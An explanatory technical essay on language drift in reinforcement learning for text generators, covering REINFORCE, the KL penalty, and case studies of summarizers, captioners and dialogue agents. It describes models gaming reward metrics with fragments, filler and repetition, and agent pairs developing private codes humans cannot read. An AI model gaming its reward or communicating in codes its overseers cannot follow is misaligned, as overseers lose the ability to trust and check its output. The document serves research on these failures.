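# Language drift in early reinforcement learning on text, and the adoption of the KL penalty

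## How reinforcement learning trains a text generator

Language drift occurs when a text generator loses the grammar or word meanings of human language as its developers train it for some other reward. Researchers often encountered it between 2015 and 2018, when they began to apply reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, to models that wrote summaries, captions and dialogue. The scores rose while the text got worse. From 2019, researchers usually subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting point. This is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, and such failures became rare after its adoption. Judging whether the penalty was the reason requires some technical background.

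### Supervised training and exposure bias

A text generator works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a text with probability 0.01.

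Supervised training adjusts the model so that human-written text becomes more probable. For a human text w₁, …, w_T the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

and training lowers it. Where the model gives the human writer's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, and the cost has no ceiling as the probability approaches zero. A model therefore pays heavily for ruling out things that people actually write.

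The method has a weakness that *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named exposure bias. During training, every prefix comes from a human. In use, the model continues from its own output, so after one odd word it is working from a kind of text it never saw in training, and errors accumulate. One proposed fix mixes the model's own words into the training prefix and keeps the human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that this can produce the wrong target. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is "walk" a second time.

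Researchers also objected that the supervised loss scores one word at a time, while they evaluated finished texts, usually with an automatic metric that counted overlapping word sequences. Reinforcement learning seemed able to address both problems, because it trains on the model's own output and can use any score of the complete text.

### The policy gradient

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the text generator is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. The action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. The standard early algorithm was REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The policy writes a text x. A reward function returns a number r(x). The algorithm subtracts a baseline b, roughly the reward one would have expected, and then moves the model's parameters θ along

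(r(x) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where π is the policy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If the text beat the baseline, all its tokens become more probable in their contexts. If it fell short, they become less probable. On average over many samples, these steps climb the expected reward. Baselines vary. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regressor to predict the reward, while Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used the score of a second summary, which the same model wrote by taking its most probable token at every step.

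A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that after "the cat" a policy with only three tokens gives "sat" 0.50, "slept" 0.30 and "the" 0.20. It happens to draw "the", and the finished text earns a reward of 0.8 against a baseline of 0.5. The network computes its probabilities from raw scores, one per token, and the formula changes each raw score by the surplus of 0.3 times (1 − p) for the drawn token and by 0.3 times (−p) for the others. With a step size of 1, "the" gains 0.24, "sat" loses 0.15 and "slept" loses 0.09. Converted back into probabilities:

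| Next token | Before | After a reward of 0.8 | After a reward of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.50 | 0.449 | 0.545 |
| slept | 0.30 | 0.286 | 0.308 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.265 | 0.148 |

The update was calculated correctly, but it made the ungrammatical "The cat the" more likely. The reward was given once, for the whole text, so every token received the same multiplier, including any that contributed nothing or did harm. With enough samples, this noise averages out and a useless token gains nothing on balance, provided that the reward really is lower for texts that contain it. In a real network, the tokens also share parameters, so an update made in one context shifts probabilities in similar contexts.

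REINFORCE needs a decent starting point. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences, and a random policy almost never produces one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start. Their supervised model, by contrast, was choosing on average among the equivalent of about 50 words at each step. The early experiments therefore began with supervised training too, so the penalty's later success cannot be explained simply by starting with a model that already wrote some English.

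### What the bare objective leaves out

REINFORCE adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward, E[r(x)], where x is sampled from the policy. This objective does not include the human text used to train the starting model. A garbled summary that scores 0.41 therefore counts as better than a clear one that scores 0.40, and training preserves grammar only to the extent that the reward depends on it. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) criticized earlier work for using supervised training only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which then overwrote what the model had learned in the supervised stage.

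Early reinforcement learning on text mostly used proxy rewards, computable scores that stand in for text quality. Paulus and colleagues trained one model purely on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human summary. That model got the highest score on two of the three ROUGE variants, but human judges rated its summaries the least readable of those they evaluated.

Even if the reward were perfect, maximizing it would push the policy to write only the highest-scoring text. Suppose two good sentences have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. A policy that splits its output evenly between them earns 0.95 on average, one that splits it nine to one in favor of the first earns 0.99, and only a policy that always writes the first earns 1.0. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the general result that, without a KL penalty, the optimal policy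 puts all probability on the top-scoring text, or on the top-scoring texts if several tie. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces this pressure to the expected-reward objective itself, and treats a KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. These results describe the optimum, and a run that stops early may be far from it, which is one reason to consider training length as a possible cause of drift.

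### KL divergence and its two directions

To penalize a policy for leaving its starting point one needs a measure of how far it has gone. Developers keep a frozen copy of the pretrained or supervised model, the reference model, and compare the two sets of probabilities. The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P, Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

in units called nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) are usually different numbers, and for language drift the difference is a practical one.

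Suppose the reference model now assigns a probability of 0.50 to "sat", 0.49 to "slept" and 0.01 to the ungrammatical "the". One policy has narrowed to writing "sat" nearly every time. Another still uses both verbs but writes "the" 30% of the time.

| | sat | slept | the | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowed policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
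| Broken policy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model depends on their order. KL(policy, reference) averages over what the policy writes, so it is large when the policy often produces text to which the reference model assigns low probability. KL(reference, policy) averages over what the reference model would write, so it is large when the policy has stopped producing some of that text. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the two directions in the same way.

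A policy that always writes "sat" has an infinite KL(reference, policy), because it gives zero probability to something the reference model writes. Its KL(policy, reference) is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The abandoned outcome adds nothing to this second sum, but its probability moves to "sat", and that produces the 0.69 nats. *TMPO* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that a policy can collapse in this second direction without penalty.

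The KL penalty used with language models is β times KL(policy, reference), subtracted from the reward. The weight β sets how heavily distance from the reference model counts against reward. This direction of KL is convenient because it can be estimated from the policy's own samples, by averaging ln π(x) − ln π_ref(x) over them, where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. KL also accumulates over a text. A policy that departs from the reference by an average of 0.1 nats at each of 50 tokens is 5 nats away over the whole text, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without the length of the text it covers.

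Supervised training uses the opposite direction of KL. Aboulalaâ shows that lowering its loss is the same as lowering KL(data, model), which is why the penalty for ruling out what people write is unlimited. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved a version of this contrast in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, for models that write out their reasoning before an answer. They defined drift as KL(human language, model), averaged over prompts. They showed that drift has a fixed finite bound under supervised training that keeps lowering its loss, but no bound under a verifiable reward, which checks only the final answer. The reasoning can therefore move arbitrarily far from human language without the reward ever falling. The theorem establishes only what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller note that how far a given run actually drifts is an empirical question.

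### Three different failures

Reports of degenerate text (output that scores well but is broken, repetitive or meaningless) often group together failures that have different symptoms and may need different fixes.

The most visible form of language drift is the breakdown of sentences. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a captioning model to describe a picture so that a second model could pick it out from a pair. Without a KL term, one of its descriptions was "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated over and over. Such failures are easy to detect with an ordinary language model, which gives these strings a tiny probability.

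Words can also change their meaning while the sentence stays grammatical. In the same experiments, another speaker came to use "tree" for the ground. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives an invented example in which a constraint on fluency alone would accept "democracy is a political system" in place of a message about two elephants and a lion. Catching this requires checking the sentence against what it is supposed to describe, and even that may not be enough. Lazaridou and colleagues restricted one speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, and in one game it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener still picked the target because the two models had settled on some private convention while training together, but a human would have had to guess.

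Collapse onto a few outputs is a separate problem. Each sentence may still be fluent, accurate and well chosen, so the loss of variety shows up only across many samples. A test that uses one output per prompt will miss it. Korbak and colleagues count falling fluency and falling diversity together as signs of "distribution collapse". The two often occur together, but a policy can lose either one and keep the other. The cat example suggests why a penalty on KL(policy, reference) might deal better with broken sentences than with lost variety.

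### The question of cause

Adding the KL penalty may have stopped the failures seen when training on reward alone, and the timing fits, but other changes in the same years could each have reduced degenerate text without it. Large pretrained models replaced small networks trained on one dataset. Reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to predict which text people prefer, replaced many of the overlap metrics. Some systems also used shorter training runs or smaller steps.

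The choice of pretrained model may also explain whether a policy drifts into garbled text, because REINFORCE can only reinforce what the policy samples. A garbled string might earn a high reward, but if the starting model produces it once in a billion attempts, it will probably never appear during training. A weaker model produces such strings far more often. The reward also matters, because training doesn't favor garbled text that scores badly.

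Current practice does not settle whether the KL penalty is necessary. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, holds that training on a proxy reward requires a strong starting model and regularization, which limits how far the optimization goes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, and that some recent developers have dropped it for rewards that follow fixed rules. If text stays readable in those systems, the penalty is not always necessary, though it may have been with the models and rewards of 2019. The claim that language drift is now rare also needs qualification, since Sullivan and Koller describe strange and sometimes illegible language in the written reasoning of recent models.

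The causes may also work together. The penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, so it preserves good English only if the reference model writes good English. It also keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model is most reliable. In a short training run, the policy may not move far enough from the reference model for the penalty to matter much. Separating these causes requires experiments that remove the penalty while keeping the model, the reward and the length of training the same.

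## Summaries, translations and captions trained on automatic metrics, 2015 to 2018

The earliest proxy rewards were the metrics researchers already used to rank their systems. Datasets for translation, summarization and captioning include human-written reference answers, and a program can quickly score a model's text against them. Supervised training could not use these scores directly, because a count of matching words gives no gradient. REINFORCE needs only the score's value, so researchers could train on the same metric they reported.

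### How fragments earn a score

BLEU, the standard metric for translation, measures what share of the model's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference. It lowers the score of translations that are too short. ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, originally measured the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the summary, but later papers usually report an F-score that balances the two shares. CIDEr, a captioning metric, also matches sequences of up to four words, but it gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset and averages over several reference captions.

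ROUGE-1 counts single words shared with a reference text, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin (2004) illustrated the variants with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L scores the first sentence higher because it has three words in the same order as the reference, while the second has two.

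The allowance for gaps also lets broken text score well. If the candidate has m words, the reference has n, and the common subsequence has L, the F-score is 2L / (m + n). Take the reference "Police killed the gunman after he fired at an officer", which has ten words, and ignore punctuation:

| Candidate | Words | Words in common | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police killed the gunman. | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |
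| Police killed the gunman. After he. At an. | 8 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Officers shot the man dead when he attacked them. | 9 | 2 | 0.21 |

The two fragments at the end of the second candidate add more than 0.3 to its score, while an accurate paraphrase scores almost zero. Under the formula, an extra word raises the expected score whenever its chance of extending the match is more than half the current score. For a summary scoring 0.38, which is typical of the systems described below, the threshold is 19%. Common words such as "in" and "the" can often exceed it even when they aren't part of a sentence.

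### MIXER and Google's translation system

Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), begins with 20 to 25 passes of supervised training over the data. The next five passes use REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each text and the supervised loss for everything before them. REINFORCE then covers another two or three words every five passes until it covers the whole text. The supervised loss therefore keeps the model close to human text for much of the training, but in the final stage human text affects the model only through the reward.

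MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on captions from 27.8 to 29.16. These scores and a page of sample headlines were the evidence that the text had improved. On headlines, however, BLEU fell from 8.16 for the supervised model to 5.80 for the model trained on ROUGE-2. This suggests that the headlines had not simply improved, since better headlines should have scored higher on both metrics. A likely reason for the drop is that this version of ROUGE-2 measured only recall, so surplus words did not lower the score until the headline reached the limit of 15 words. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that a model should be trained on whichever metric will be used to evaluate it.

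A year later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) applied reinforcement learning to a far larger translation model. The model had eight encoder and eight decoder layers, each 1,024 units wide, and its English-to-French version was trained on 36 million sentence pairs. Wu, Schuster and colleagues first trained it on human translations until it stopped improving, then switched to a reward they called GLEU, a variant of BLEU that works better on single sentences. GLEU is the smaller of precision and recall over sequences of one to four tokens. The baseline for each source sentence was the average reward of 15 sampled translations. To stabilize this second stage, they used an early mixed objective, which adds a supervised term to the reinforcement-learning loss. The supervised term had a weight of 0.017, against 1 for the reward.

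After reinforcement learning, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 on English to French. On English to German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development data. Combining eight models gave 40.35 for French before reinforcement learning and 41.16 after. People fluent in both languages then rated 500 examples on a scale from 0 to 6. The average ratings were 4.46 before reinforcement learning, 4.44 after, and 4.82 for human translations.

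Wu and colleagues suggested that the sample might have been too small, that the BLEU gain might have been too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match what people value. They considered the result doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data. The ratings also gave no sign that the French translations got worse. The experiment combined a strong supervised model, a supervised term and a reward that checked both precision and recall, so it cannot show which of them kept the language intact. Choshen and colleagues later asked how much reinforcement learning contributes to such gains in translation.

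### Captions trained on CIDEr and SPICE

Captioning shows the reward's effect more clearly, because captioning researchers often dropped the supervised term altogether. They usually used an algorithm from IBM, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Its baseline, which Paulus and colleagues later used, is the score of the output the model produces when it chooses the most probable word at each step. With CIDEr as the reward, the system raised the best CIDEr score on the public leaderboard of COCO, the standard captioning dataset, from 104.9 to 114.7.

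They also trained the same small model on four metrics in turn. One of these, METEOR, gives credit for matching word stems and synonyms. The first row below shows the supervised model's scores, and the other rows show how each reward changed them.

| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
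| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric was highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr raised all four metrics, whereas training on METEOR raised METEOR but lowered the other three below the supervised model's scores. Since the model and algorithm were held fixed, the choice of reward determined whether the gain carried over to other metrics.

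Rennie and colleagues first had to fix their CIDEr reward. An early version did not count the end-of-sentence token as a word, and most of the gains came from captions ending in fragments such as "with a" and "and a". The version of CIDEr they used already had two safeguards against such gaming, but they were not enough. Counting the end token as a word solved the problem completely, probably because captions that broke off then lost matches with the references. References often contain "water" followed by the end of the sentence, for example, but hardly ever "a" followed by the end.

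Captions could lose variety while remaining readable. For a photograph of a gull-like bird over the sea, the supervised ensemble and the CIDEr-trained ensemble both ranked "a white bird flying over a body of water" first. The average log probability per word was −0.455 for the supervised ensemble and −0.025 for the CIDEr-trained one. Over nine words, that raises the probability of this exact caption from about 2% to about 80%. One image is weak evidence, but training on expected reward should shift probability in this direction, and no grammar check would have detected the change.

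SPICE, a captioning metric from 2016, parses the candidate and reference captions into graphs of objects, attributes and relations and compares the graphs, so it ignores word order almost entirely. Its designers had found that it agreed with human ratings better than any other metric, which made it look like an ideal reward. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016), Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained a model with SPICE as the reward. For a picture of a fire truck, the model wrote a caption that included "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" and continued until it hit the 30-word limit.

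In their explanation, a metric should give high scores to the captions people like, and people should like the captions that get high scores. SPICE has only the first property. Checking a metric against human ratings of ordinary captions tests mainly for the first, because nearly all of those captions are grammatical. Reinforcement learning depends on the second, because it searches for whatever scores highly.

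Noise from giving every word the same multiplier is a poor explanation for the SPICE failure. Liu and colleagues estimated the value of each word separately, by having the model finish the caption several times from that point and averaging the scores, but the captions still broke down under SPICE. When they changed the reward to an equal mixture of SPICE and CIDEr, which they named SPIDEr, the same model and algorithm produced ordinary sentences such as "a red fire truck is on a city street". That stage of training used no supervised term.

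Liu and colleagues showed captions for 492 images to three raters each. The raters accepted 38% of the supervised model's captions as "not bad", and significantly more from the models trained on metrics. They accepted 4 percentage points more from the model trained on SPIDEr than from the one trained on a combination of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, although the second model led on every standard metric. In a separate check, raters accepted 87% of human captions. The written definitions of the ratings cover whether a caption describes the image correctly and do not mention grammar, so the test is better evidence about accuracy than about fluency. The test did not include the model trained on SPICE, so the evidence against SPICE is a set of printed examples, though these are clear.

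### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues, at Salesforce, applied the self-critical method to text longer than COCO captions, which are about ten words long. Their summaries averaged 53 tokens, and the news articles they summarized averaged 632. The training set had 287,113 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They first trained a supervised model, then continued from it in two separate runs, one with reinforcement learning alone and one with a mixed objective.

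Let yˢ be a summary sampled for article x, and ŷ the most-probable-token summary that serves as the baseline. The loss for the purely reinforced model is

L_rl = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) · Σₜ log p(yₜˢ | y₁ˢ, …, yₜ₋₁ˢ, x)

where r is the ROUGE-L score. If the sampled summary scores 0.42 and the other 0.38, the factor in front is −0.04, and lowering the loss makes the sampled summary more probable.

For the human evaluation, Paulus and colleagues randomly selected 100 test articles. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. They saw the article and all its summaries side by side, without knowing which system had written each one.

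| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed objective | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Readability fell by more than two and a half points while ROUGE-1 rose by almost three. Relevance also fell, so the broken style did not come with better content. The mixed model scored only slightly higher than the supervised one, and without error bars that difference is weak evidence that it is better. The gap between the mixed model and the purely reinforced one is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

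Summaries of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button illustrate what the raters saw. The summary from the model trained only with reinforcement learning opens with two good sentences, largely copied from the article, then breaks into fragments and ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary and 44.00 for the summary from the model trained with both methods. Paulus and colleagues found that short, truncated sentences near the end were the most common problem in the reinforcement-only model's output. Repetition was less of a risk because their decoder could not produce the same three-token sequence twice in a summary.

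They also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. The way the F-score is calculated may explain this, since adding a word pair raises the expected score if its chance of matching exceeds half the current score. With ROUGE-2 scores near 0.15, that threshold is below 8%.

Several of these failures occurred at the end of the text. The Button summary ended in fragments, the ROUGE-2 and SPICE models did not stop where they should have, and the early CIDEr captions broke off after "with a". Overlap metrics are least informative there because they count matches and give little or no credit for finishing a sentence.

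The supervised model's Button summary already contained a fragment as a full sentence, "The Briton." Reinforcement learning did not have to invent fragments, because the starting model already produced them and ROUGE rewarded them. That model was small, with a decoder 400 units wide, and apart from its initial word vectors it had learned English only from the news dataset. Reinforcement learning would have had far fewer fragments to reinforce in a model that almost never wrote them, though Paulus and colleagues did not test one.

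### The mixed objective and its small weight

Paulus and colleagues reasoned that the supervised loss is in effect a language model's loss, so keeping it in the training should keep the summaries natural. Their mixed objective is

L_mixed = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml

where L_ml is the supervised loss on the human summary. They set γ = 0.9984, which leaves the supervised term a weight of 0.0016, or one part in 625. It would be easy to conclude that the term hardly mattered. But the two losses are on different scales, and Paulus and colleagues describe γ as a correction for that difference.

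The supervised update has the same form as the REINFORCE update, but it uses the human writer's word instead of the sampled one, and its multiplier is always 1. In REINFORCE, the multiplier is the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is usually a few hundredths if ROUGE runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a summary has reached the point where human writers always stop, and the model can either stop or add one filler word. The filler raises the expected reward by Δ, and the model gives it a probability p. On average, the reward pushes the filler's raw score up by 0.9984 · p(1 − p)Δ, and the supervised term pushes it down by 0.0016 · p. The two balance when p is about 1 − 0.0016/Δ. With reinforcement learning alone, any positive Δ, however tiny, drives p toward 1. The supervised term changes this:

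| Gain from the filler word (Δ) | Long-run probability, reward only | Long-run probability, mixed objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.020 | 1 | 0.92 |

Filler adds little to the score. In a 53-token summary with a ROUGE-L of 0.38 and a reference of equal length, an extra word with a 30% chance of matching raises the expected score by about 0.002. A weight of 0.0016 is therefore enough to suppress most filler while still allowing changes that raise ROUGE substantially. This simplified calculation assumes that what the model learns from human summaries carries over to its own. It also depends on the reward's scale, because the same weight would have been a hundred times weaker relative to the reward if the program had computed ROUGE from 0 to 100.

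The experiment is better evidence than the calculation. Both reinforced models began from the same supervised model and had the same reward and learning rate, and adding the supervised term raised readability from 4.18 to 7.04. It also reduced the gain over the supervised model on ROUGE-L, the metric in the reward, from 3.59 points to 1.41. On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, the supervised term lowered ROUGE-1 only slightly, from 47.22 to 47.03.

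The supervised term did not correct errors of content. The mixed summary of the Button article consists of proper sentences, but one of them makes Button someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", a claim that is not in the article. The supervised summary had included a made-up visit to Azerbaijan. Anchoring a model to human text keeps its writing close to the style of human summaries, but a small model can imitate that style without getting the facts right.

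*Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by members of the same group, kept γ at 0.9984. To make summaries copy less, it added a reward for three-word sequences that do not occur in the article. Random words would also satisfy such a reward, but its weight was only 0.1, against 0.9 for ROUGE-L. It was also multiplied by the summary's relative length so that the model could not earn a high reward with a very short summary. The share of new three-word sequences on the validation data rose from 24.2% to 39.9%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 41.02 to 40.61. Training included the supervised term and ROUGE throughout, which limited how far novelty could go. Some versions also had a separate language model inside the decoder to help with wording, but it was pretrained only on the summaries in the same dataset.

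### Choosing sentences instead of writing words

Another remedy was to avoid using the reward to train the network that wrote the text. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) split the task between two networks. An extractor picks sentences from the article, and a second network rewrites each one in shorter form. They first trained both with supervised learning, then froze the rewriting network and trained the extractor with reinforcement learning.

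For each sentence it picks, the extractor receives as its reward the ROUGE-L score of the rewritten version against the corresponding sentence of the human summary. To teach it when to stop, Chen and Bansal also gave it an explicit stop action, rewarded with the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary, and gave no reward for sentences beyond the number in the human summary. The extractor could still game ROUGE by choosing odd sentences, but it could not make the second network write "In. And." unless that network already tended to.

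On the original version of the CNN and *Daily Mail* data, reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04, and a further step that filtered out repetition between sentences raised it to 40.88. Chen and Bansal then had three people compare each of 100 summaries with those of a well-known supervised system. On readability, their system won 133 comparisons and lost 128, with 39 ties, and on relevance it won 137 and lost 120. The two systems were about equally fluent, which was the aim. The comparison did not include the same system before reinforcement learning, so the votes alone don't show that training preserved fluency. That conclusion also depends on the design, in which reinforcement learning did not change the part that writes the summaries.

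The restriction apparently did little harm, since training the rewriting network on the reward as well did not improve overall ROUGE in their preliminary experiments. They suspected that rewarding sentences one by one encouraged the network to repeat itself across sentences.

### Human text as an anchor

Other methods prevented this kind of breakdown before the KL penalty did. In summarization, adding a supervised term was enough, and so was freezing the writer. In captioning, a better reward prevented it without any anchor, in networks about as small as the ones that failed. The captioning result is evidence against the idea that small models break down whatever the reward. But small size may still have contributed in summarization, where the texts were five times as long and the starting model already wrote fragments. None of these experiments varied the size of the model while keeping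 the reward fixed.

None of them shows how long a remedy would have kept working, either. A supervised term with a fixed weight can outweigh a small gain in the metric but not a large one, so longer training might have led to broken text that scored well enough to overcome it. Wu and colleagues stopped training when BLEU on their development data levelled off, which limited the chance of this happening.

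The supervised term also applies to different text from the later KL penalty. It trains the model to continue human text as a human did. Once the model has written "To lead 2,000 laps." it is in a situation that no human summary contains, and the term can help there only through what the network has learned elsewhere. The KL penalty applies to the policy's own output, however bad. The supervised term also needs human answers to the task, whereas the KL penalty can be computed on any text the policy writes. Summarization datasets contain hundreds of thousands of these answers, and researchers training negotiation agents in the same years could use recorded human dialogues for their supervised updates. When the reward is a sentiment score on freely written text, for example, there are no human answers and the supervised term has no obvious target.

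## Dialogue and negotiation agents that left ordinary English, 2016 to 2018

ROUGE compares each summary with a fixed human text, so even a garbled summary must share words with that text to score well. The reward for two agents that talk to each other may have no such link to human language. If it depends only on whether they complete a task together, any code works as long as both agents use it the same way. When both are learning, the code can also change during training.

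### Why a private code can earn full reward

Suppose a speaker must tell a listener whether to take a hat or a ball, each half the time, and both earn 1 point if the listener takes the right one. With probability p the speaker swaps the two words, and with probability q the listener swaps their meanings. The expected reward is

(1 − p)(1 − q) + pq

This equals 1 if neither agent ever swaps or if both always do. If the listener is frozen and uses the ordinary meanings (q = 0), the reward is 1 − p, so swapping lowers it. If the listener already swaps 60% of the time, the reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, so training pushes the speaker to swap too.

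If both agents start with the ordinary meanings, the reward discourages either one from being the first to swap them. New expressions are easier to establish. If the speaker occasionally writes "ball ball" when the listener should take the ball, the listener can learn this expression without unlearning anything. "Ball ball" then earns the same reward as "take the ball", so the speaker has no incentive to return to English.

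### Hand-written rewards for chatbots

Some experiments with two agents did not have this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) scored each reply by its wording, not by whether a partner completed a task. They wanted chatbots that could keep a conversation going. Their supervised model, trained on roughly 80 million message-and-reply pairs from subtitles, often answered "I don't know" or kept repeating "See you later."

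In their method, two simulated agents exchanged up to five turns, and each reply earned

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The first score, r₁, was high when the supervised model gave a low probability to eight stock dull replies as the next turn. The second, r₂, fell when an agent's turn resembled its own previous one. The third, r₃, was the average log probability per token of the reply, given the two preceding turns, plus a similar term for how well the reply predicted the turn before it. Li and colleagues added r₃ because they expected some ungrammatical or incoherent replies to score well without it.

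This third score contains one of the two terms in the later KL penalty, ln π_ref(x), measured with the supervised model. This term adds −1.15 to the reward if the words of a reply typically have a probability of 0.1 under that model, and −3.45 if they typically have a probability of 0.001, so it penalizes gibberish heavily. The score lacks the other term, ln π(x), which protects variety. On its own, r₃ would therefore favor the most predictable reply, and only the other two scores counteracted that.

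The final model's simulated conversations lasted an average of 4.48 turns before an agent gave a dull reply or repeated itself, compared with 2.68 for the supervised model and 3.40 for an intermediate model trained on a score like r₃ alone. Human judges comparing whole conversations preferred the final model's in 72% of cases and the intermediate model's in 12%. When they compared single replies, the result was nearly even, at 40% to 36%.

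The failures Li and colleagues reported were in readable English. In one, the agents cycled endlessly through giving a name, asking an age, and answering "Twelve. What's your name?" Because r₂ compared only an agent's consecutive turns, it did not penalize a cycle of three lines. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that human ratings would be better. They did not train a version without r₃, so it is unknown how much r₃ helped keep the replies grammatical.

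### Codes invented from scratch

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game in which the reward did depend on a partner. In a toy version, an answerer sees one of 64 objects, which vary in shape, color and style, with four options for each. A questioner has to find out two of these attributes, such as color and shape. Each agent writes one symbol per round for two rounds, and both earn a reward if the questioner then names the right values. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training.

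When the questioner had three symbols and the answerer had four, the agents settled on a code that a person could work out. For example, the questioner used X to ask about color, and the answerer replied 1 for purple. But if the answerer had 64 or more symbols, it ignored the questions and used a separate symbol for every object.

Several of the same researchers then looked more closely at when agents develop a readable code. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained small neural networks on the same kind of game with REINFORCE and held back a fifth of the objects for testing. The agents scored almost perfectly on the training objects under every condition. The held-back objects showed whether the code was compositional, with separate meanings for each symbol that the agents could recombine.

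With 64 symbols each, the agents got both attributes right for only 25.6% of the unseen objects. Two answers from 64 symbols allow 4,096 different messages, far more than are needed for 64 objects, and the answerer assigned pairs of symbols to objects arbitrarily. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. The agents therefore had no agreed pair for an object that had not occurred in training.

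Kottur and colleagues next gave the questioner three symbols, one per attribute, and the answerer twelve, one per attribute value. This did not produce the sensible code they had expected. Once the answerer knows which two attributes matter, only 16 combinations of values are possible, but 12 symbols over two rounds allow 144 messages. The answerer used the surplus to make the meaning of its second symbol depend on its first.

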